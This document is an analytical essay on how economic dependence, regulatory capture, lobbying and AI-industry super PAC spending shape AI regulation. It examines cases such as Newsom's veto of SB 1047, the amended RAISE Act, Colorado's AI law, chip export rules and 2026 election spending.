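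Economic dependence can weaken regulation without any company making a threat. In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Farrelly (2007) describes the market's punishment for change as automatic and asks why a government doesn't simply double the minimum wage overnight. On Farrelly's reading, the market holds back change but doesn't completely stop it.

The theory predicts that officials will avoid the rules investors fear most, such as a limit on how fast AI may advance, and accept rules that cost companies little, such as a duty to publish a safety policy. This is hard to prove, because a rule that nobody proposes leaves no record. Officials may also have a good reason to hold back, since job losses do real harm. Their fear distorts policy only if they expect more damage than a rule is likely to cause. A 45-day review of one new model would cost the economy very little, so an official who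 rejected it to protect growth would be overreacting.

Governments can regulate business strictly even when they depend on it for economic growth. In 1970, for example, Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act and a law that created a federal workplace safety agency. David Vogel's history *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) argues that American business has the most influence when the public worries about the economy, and less when people take growth for granted. By that reasoning, a boom should make regulation easier, unless officials think the boom depends on the industry they want to regulate.

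### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them money or keep out their competitors. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea.

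Companies can have a stronger incentive to fight a rule than the public has to defend it. If weakening a rule would earn five companies $100 million each and cost 340 million Americans $2 each, the public would lose $680 million, more than the $500 million the companies would gain. But each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying, while hardly anybody would give up an afternoon to save $2. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

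Stigler's claim was too broad, as an essay in ProMarket argues. He did allow for exceptions, conceding in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It warns that a central AI regulator could also come under pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

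Critics often allege capture whenever a company likes a rule. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with the historian David Moss. Suppose a state senate removes outside audits from an AI bill after developers object. To show capture, a critic would have to do three things:

1. Give a defensible account of the public interest, and explain why it requires audits.
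2. Show that the bill moved away from that interest and toward what the developers wanted.
3. Show that the developers tried to bring about the change and that their efforts plausibly caused much of it.

If the senators had already decided that no competent auditors existed, the critic's argument would fail at the last step, no matter how much the developers had donated. This standard protects officials from lazy accusations, but it will also miss some real cases because the most useful evidence is usually private.

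### Too big to prosecute

In December 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to maintain proper controls against money laundering and had broken American sanctions. According to the Justice Department, drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and accepted an outside monitor for five years. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges if it complied with the agreement.

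A conviction could have led regulators to revoke the subsidiary's licence to operate in the United States. British officials had warned their American counterparts about the danger to the financial system. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee reported that senior Justice Department officials had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because of this fear. Attorney General Eric Holder had told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", though he later said no bank was too big to charge.

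The fear had some basis, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002 and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later. But Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014 and kept operating, which suggests that officials had exaggerated the danger of convicting a large bank.

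This theory predicts that officials will fine or negotiate with a leading AI developer but avoid any order that might ruin it. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank's failure can spread to its creditors within hours, while many customers of a failed AI developer could move to a rival. Still, the developer's lenders and shareholders would lose money, and some hospitals or government offices might have built their systems around its model. Officials are less likely to face an all-or-nothing choice, as they did with HSBC, if the law gives them milder powers, such as delaying one release.

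### Competition among states

States compete for investment, and a state that expects to lose a project may relax its rules to keep it. In a 1933 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis described how states had competed to attract companies by loosening their corporate laws. He called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity". New Jersey led until it tightened its laws in 1913, and Delaware then took much of its business.

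The pressure is just as strong for factories and offices. Amazon received 238 bids when it invited proposals for a second headquarters in 2017. The pressure also exists abroad. Social Science Works, a German organisation, sees Lindblom's "privileged position of business" in the dealings between Elon Musk and the government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory.

For AI, competition between states is likely to weaken rules that apply where a company builds. A data centre can move from Virginia to Texas, so each state has a reason to offer tax breaks and quick permits. Competition is likely to have much less effect on rules that apply where a company sells. New York's RAISE Act covers models deployed in the state, so a developer would have to stop serving New Yorkers to escape it, and moving its offices to Florida wouldn't be enough. A large state's strict rules can also spread to other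 states, which Vogel calls the California effect.

### The government as customer, shareholder and pupil

An agency that uses a company's model every day has a reason to want the company to do well. The agency also has power over the company, as the Pentagon showed when it punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use. A government that is a large customer can therefore treat one supplier too gently and another too harshly. In both cases, the agency may put its own needs ahead of public safety.

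Government ownership creates a clearer conflict of interest. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Any rule that reduces demand for Intel's chips now also reduces the value of a public asset. The public wealth fund that Sam Altman discussed with Bernie Sanders would extend this conflict to AI developers. Its purpose is to give ordinary people a share of the profits, but that share would also give them a financial reason to oppose strict rules.

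Governments also draw on the industry's expertise. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe companies paying for technical posts in government and hiring former officials. One former congressional staffer told them that technical expertise in a congressional office sometimes makes extreme regulation less likely. The experts might be protecting the industry, or they might be able to spot an unworkable bill. In 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, *Fortune* reported. Such hires are legal within limits, but officials who hope for similar jobs may hesitate to antagonize the industry.

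This theory predicts that officials will adopt the industry's definitions and tests, even when nobody offers them anything, because they have no others.

### When voters pay attention

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests that business has less influence over regulation when the public cares about the issue. Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about the subject. Politicians and journalists deferred to managers, who seemed to understand it, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. But executive pay angered the public, so politicians could win votes by ignoring business.

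On this account, money and expertise matter most when the public is paying little attention. AI companies should do well in disputes over how to define a reportable incident and badly in disputes over household electricity bills. A scandal might force Congress to pass a law, but the public could lose interest before an agency wrote the detailed rules.

Culpepper's theory is a better reply to Stigler than to Lindblom. Public attention can overcome lobbying, but voters also pay attention to unemployment. If people came to believe that a safety rule would cause a recession, more attention could make officials more cautious about regulating.

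By 2026 AI had become a prominent political issue. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. It's less clear that this anger extends to frontier safety, because a person can vote against a data centre over its noise or water use and have no opinion on who should audit a model.

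### What policy experts saw

Much of the industry's influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who were likely to have seen it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The anonymous interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most.

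| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information about AI systems | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

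Setting the agenda means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. Some interviewees gave the example of voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House promises, which they worried would set the terms for later laws. That is roughly what happened in California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier AI laws build on the companies' own policies. The result might still be good policy, and Wei and colleagues stress that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

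Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the form of capture people usually associate with Stigler. Most interviewees also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence.

The sample was small and not random, and a prepared list may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, so they don't measure how strongly it affected any decision. The interviews also took place before any of the three state frontier laws and more than a year before the first large AI super PAC, so donations would probably rank higher today.

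*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles can document attempts at influence well, but Carpenter's standard requires evidence of whether an official would have decided differently without the pressure, which they seldom provide.

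### Lobbying in Washington

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. The available figures cover different periods, so the rows in this table are not a ranking. The half-year amounts come from a *Financial Times* report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The quarterly amounts come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

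| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Highest of any big technology company that quarter |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
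| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | July to September | About $7.5 million | Up 61 percent on a year earlier |

The last row implies that the three companies spent about $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that a wider group of 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first three months of 2026.

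These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's half-year lobbying spending equals about 42 minutes of its average sales in 2026. The totals also don't show what a company asked for, and Anthropic has lobbied for some rules that OpenAI opposes. But companies can afford far more lobbyists than their critics can. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

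### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In the 2026 congressional races, AI money went mainly to two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

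Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network on the condition that the money not go to elections. The condition matters legally, but a donation that covers a group's other costs can make it easier for the group to raise election money elsewhere.

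Meta set up its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and concentrated on the states. *The New York Times* reported early in 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million. States were an obvious target because Congress had passed no frontier safety law. By August, super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were spending in state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

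The totals in news reports vary because they measure different things. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats excludes state races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, including money those groups had not spent. The widely quoted figure of $250 million also covers cryptocurrency, which accounted for $170 million of it, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

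### What the money bought

The two networks fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-authored the RAISE Act. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, and Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

| Race | Network and position | Spending | Result |
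|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
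| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Republicans did badly in general that November, so these defeats don't show that AI money drove voters away. There is better evidence of a backlash in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews used the industry's support against her opponent, Graham, and called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

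Leading the Future had become cautious by then. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculates that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That fits Culpepper's theory, since the networks became less visible once the public was hostile.

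Political spending can have influence even when it fails to win elections. White explains that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC gives relatively small amounts to candidates who are already likely to win, which rewards allies and makes its record look better. Some of its power comes from legislators' fear that it will spend against them next time. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might drop an AI bill without receiving or losing any money, and campaign finance reports would not record that decision.

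Public First's spending on Bores contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The split also weakens any theory that treats the AI industry as one interest, because legislators who support regulation may now get help from one AI-funded network as well as attacks from another. But the two sides are not equal, and only some of Public First's preferred rules would limit its donors. Both networks draw on fortunes that depend on frontier development, and no comparable network represents people who want to stop it altogether.

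## Have officials held back to protect the economy?

Fear of losing investment seldom leaves a record, so anyone who thinks economic dependence has weakened AI rules has to work from what officials said and did. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- An official gives the economy as a reason for rejecting or weakening a rule. This is the most direct evidence, though politicians also cite growth to justify decisions they made for other reasons.
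- Legislators weaken a rule soon after somebody warns that it will drive away investment. The warning often comes from a group that also spends money on elections, so fear of the group can look like fear for the economy.
- Places that depend more on AI adopt weaker rules. Few states have frontier laws, so any pattern could be a coincidence.

Officials may also hold back because they want to beat China, dislike regulation, doubt that the danger is real, or don't know what rule to write. Dependence can make them cautious even if they don't intend to spare anyone. The charge that they know a rule is needed and withhold it to prevent a crash is much more serious.

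### President Trump and the golden goose

On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, share prices slipped at the prospect of slower data centre construction. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Trump wrote the same day that people were raising concerns about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" At the White House on September 29, Trump predicted "unbelievable growth" from AI. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

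A president is unlikely to state an economic motive more plainly than that. But Trump gave another reason on September 14, when he said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to slow AI mainly to rivalry with China. Trump also disliked AI regulation before the economy depended on AI as heavily as it does now. He revoked President Biden's AI order in his first days back in office in January 2025.

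His allies had further reasons. Vice President JD Vance suspected that companies "begging the government to regulate them" were offering a Trojan horse. David Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow themselves down if they were so worried. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress did not yet understand. Vance and Sacks distrust the companies' motives, while Johnson cites a lack of expertise, so none of these arguments depends on fear of a recession.

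The administration has also been willing to harm Anthropic, a leading AI company. It suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June and barred the company from military contracts. On September 14 Trump boasted that he had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If he had put protecting AI investment above everything else, he would probably not have acted against one of its largest recipients.

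On most questions about frontier safety, the goals of economic growth and beating China both lead to a policy of building faster. The two goals conflict when a Chinese company wants to buy American chips.

### Chip exports

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

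Those reversals seem to put sales ahead of security. Officials also argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would buy fewer from Chinese manufacturers. Still, the government collects a quarter of the revenue, which gives it a direct financial interest in the sales.

By contrast, the November 2026 rule tightened export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for chips they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain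 a licence.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the remote access rule. The Treasury, which has reason to worry about growth and share prices, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed robust regulation.

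Competition with China and the politics of that month both explain this better than economic dependence does. Business Standard reports that an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter export controls. But the rule is a weaker counterexample than its cost suggests, because Washington accepted a loss of some foreign business while leaving the domestic boom alone. The rule exempts many shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries, and Nvidia can sell many of the affected chips to other customers while demand remains strong. It also formally scrapped most of a wider Biden-era licensing system that the industry had protested against.

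### Governor Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047 would have made AI companies liable if they skipped required safety measures and their technology then caused major harm. The legislature passed it on August 28, 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling AI "foundational to America's economic growth". OpenAI, Meta and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic gave it less than a full endorsement.

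On September 17 Governor Newsom discussed SB 1047 at a technology conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He worried that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. He vetoed the bill twelve days later.

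Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he mostly criticised the bill's design. He objected that it applied to models that were expensive to train, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared the bill would give the public "a false sense of security" and wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

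Governor Newsom later signed SB 53, which also has a computing threshold, so his objection to size thresholds probably did not decide his veto of SB 1047. The main difference was how much each bill required of the companies. SB 1047 would have exposed them to liability for a disaster, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a policy and follow it.

Newsom's supporters can reply that he had learned more by then. He convened a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 drew on their report. He had also wondered in 2024 which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Such doubt is a separate explanation from dependence on the industry, but dependence can strengthen it, because an official who fears losing a valuable industry will usually ask for more proof of danger before regulating it.

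Late amendments weakened SB 53 before it reached Governor Newsom's desk. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that they cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed reporting rules and removed outside audits, after industry lobbyists had complained to the bill's author, Scott Wiener. Wiener did not answer a request for records of those contacts, and the legislature declined to release them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lobbyists warned of lost investment or raised other concerns. When Newsom signed the law, he said California could protect its communities while ensuring that the AI industry "continues to thrive" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

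### What happened to New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's law (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). A compromise followed (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

| | Bill the legislature passed | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
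|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train models | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer may not release them | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

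The change in coverage could matter a good deal, because a start-up can spend heavily on a powerful model before it earns any revenue. Hochul's proposal also dropped the sponsors' provision covering companies that train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

Hochul did not give an economic reason. In her approval message, she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That objection might explain clearer definitions, but it hardly explains a 90 percent cut in the fines.

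Warnings about the economy came first. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and texted New Yorkers that the bill would destroy jobs. But the super PAC Leading the Future was attacking Alex Bores in the same weeks, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that it had scared Hochul. One of the super PAC's main backers also helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, San Francisco Public Press reports, citing *The New York Times*. Her spokesperson said donations have "no impact on government decisions". Bores, who was on the other side, also co-hosted an event that raised almost $250,000 for her.

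Hochul's proposal went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had asked. The group's lobbyists preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources. This makes it less likely that Hochul was simply doing what local businesses wanted. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the agreement for reducing differences between state rules, and Hochul may also have wanted to reduce them while Trump was threatening to sue states over their AI laws. Fear for New York's economy may have contributed, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its influence from that of lobbying, campaign money or a wish to match California.

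### Colorado's three attempts

Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it applied to many ordinary employers and was not a frontier safety law. Governor Jared Polis signed it but wrote to legislators that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on the industry, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reports.

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Joint letters to the legislature asked for a pause until 2027 so that Colorado could protect consumers without "driving business away from our state", as Complete Colorado (2026) reports. At a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* gives cost as another reason for delay. The state's budget director expected to spend $2.5 million to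 $5 million a year carrying out the law.

Companies openly threatened to leave. Blake Scholl, the head of the Denver aircraft company Boom Supersonic, said Texas and North Carolina wanted his business and "we might leave". Palantir, a data company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026 after listing the AI law in its securities filings as a possible burden, PYMNTS reports. Companies list almost any conceivable risk in such filings, so the listing doesn't show that the law caused the move. Supporters of the law deny that it would drive innovation away.

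Robert Rodriguez, the senator who wrote the law, ordered the 2025 delay after the technology industry rejected a compromise that consumer groups, unions and other businesses had accepted. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying, according to News From The States. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing the law in a case brought by xAI and joined by the Justice Department (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, 2026). Four days later, legislators introduced a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. It takes effect in January 2027. By the time Polis signed it, Rodriguez had told CBS News that his original law was "pretty aggressive".

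The 2025 delay is consistent with a fear of losing investment, but the employers who might have left were mostly users of AI. States ordinarily compete for business this way, and could have done so without an AI boom. The court order better explains the timing of the 2026 replacement. Polis had also supported a ten-year national moratorium on state AI laws, so he might have wanted a weaker law even if no company had mentioned leaving.

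### Do the most dependent places have the weakest rules?

California depends heavily on taxes from technology workers' stock pay, but it was the first state to regulate frontier AI safety. That is the opposite of what we would expect if financial dependence simply deterred regulation. Governor Newsom has since signed laws on AI and layoffs that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed.

California's rules cost the companies little, however. The maximum penalty is less than a day's revenue for a large developer. In July 2026 Illinois, which has no comparable cluster of frontier developers, required yearly outside audits. Two months later Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems but does not require companies to use them, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry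 McNerney. California therefore has the mildest of the three frontier laws, although its economy has the most to lose. The order in which the laws passed could explain this as well as economic caution does, because New York and Illinois started from California's text and added to it.

Florida also partly fits the theory. It has no personal income tax, so a fall in technology workers' pay would barely affect its budget, and OpenAI's headquarters are in California. Its attorney general could ask a court to stop OpenAI from building new models while another state bore most of the cost. But Alabama, New York and dozens of other states also have less to lose than California and never asked for such an order, so low dependence on the industry can't be the whole reason.

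Local governments have turned down AI investment far more readily than states or Congress. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre project, and St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. A town without data centres gives up future revenue when it refuses one, which hurts less than losing money it already spends on schools. Loudoun County, the county most dependent on data centres in the country, is a harder case for the theory that officials hold back to protect the economy. In March 2025, when data centres supplied almost a third of its revenue, its supervisors ended the automatic right to build them in much of the county because residents were tired of the industry. Existing data centres could stay and keep paying tax, but the change made it harder for the industry to grow.

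| Decision | What explains it best |
|---|---|
| Newsom's veto of SB 1047 | Dependence, reinforced by doubt about the risk |
| The mild requirements of SB 53 | Dependence or lobbying |
| Colorado's delay in 2025 | Fear of losing employers in general, with lobbying |
| Colorado's replacement law in 2026 | The court order |
| Changes to the RAISE Act | Impossible to separate lobbying, elections and the economy |
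| Trump's refusal to restrict frontier AI | Impossible to separate growth, China and ideology |
| The November 2026 chip rule | Competition with China |
| Local limits on data centres | Residents' opposition |

Economic dependence seems to affect how much a rule costs AI companies more than whether a government passes one. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best single example because he named the economic worry before he acted and later accepted a law with a similar threshold that cost companies less. Even so, the evidence shows only that the worry mattered, not that he would have signed the bill without it.

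### What voters want

Public opinion can't explain the weak federal rules. Nine in ten Americans told Quinnipiac that they wanted guardrails, and 80 percent told Gallup in 2025 that the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In New York, 84 percent supported the RAISE Act in polls cited by San Francisco Public Press, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the original bill were in favour.

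But slower AI is easy to support in a survey. Pollsters seldom ask whether people would support a rule that cost them part of their retirement savings, and an official who expects voters to punish a recession more than the lack of a safety law could reasonably discount these results. Still, some candidates in competitive races decided that caution was the safer position. Basu reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said after reading Amodei's essay that "we must slow down development".

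### Would the government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" to help pay for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place.

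Later that month Sacks cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote, adding that the country could not afford to go backwards. The two statements are compatible, because a government can let one company fail and still do a lot to sustain investment in the industry, for example by speeding up permits or blocking state laws. It can also change its mind in a crisis. The administration showed that it was willing to put public money into a struggling technology company when it bought a stake in Intel.

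Sacks's warning about a recession is the closest any official has come in public to saying that the industry must be protected to prevent a crash. But he did not say that he knew a safety rule was necessary and opposed it to protect share prices. He has long argued that the dangers are exaggerated. If he believes that, he isn't knowingly trading safety for growth, though a booming economy may make the belief more comfortable.

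To prove the charge, investigators would need evidence like the overruled recommendation to prosecute HSBC. No such evidence about an AI company has become public, but this is only mildly reassuring because the House committee didn't publish its findings on HSBC until three and a half years after the settlement.
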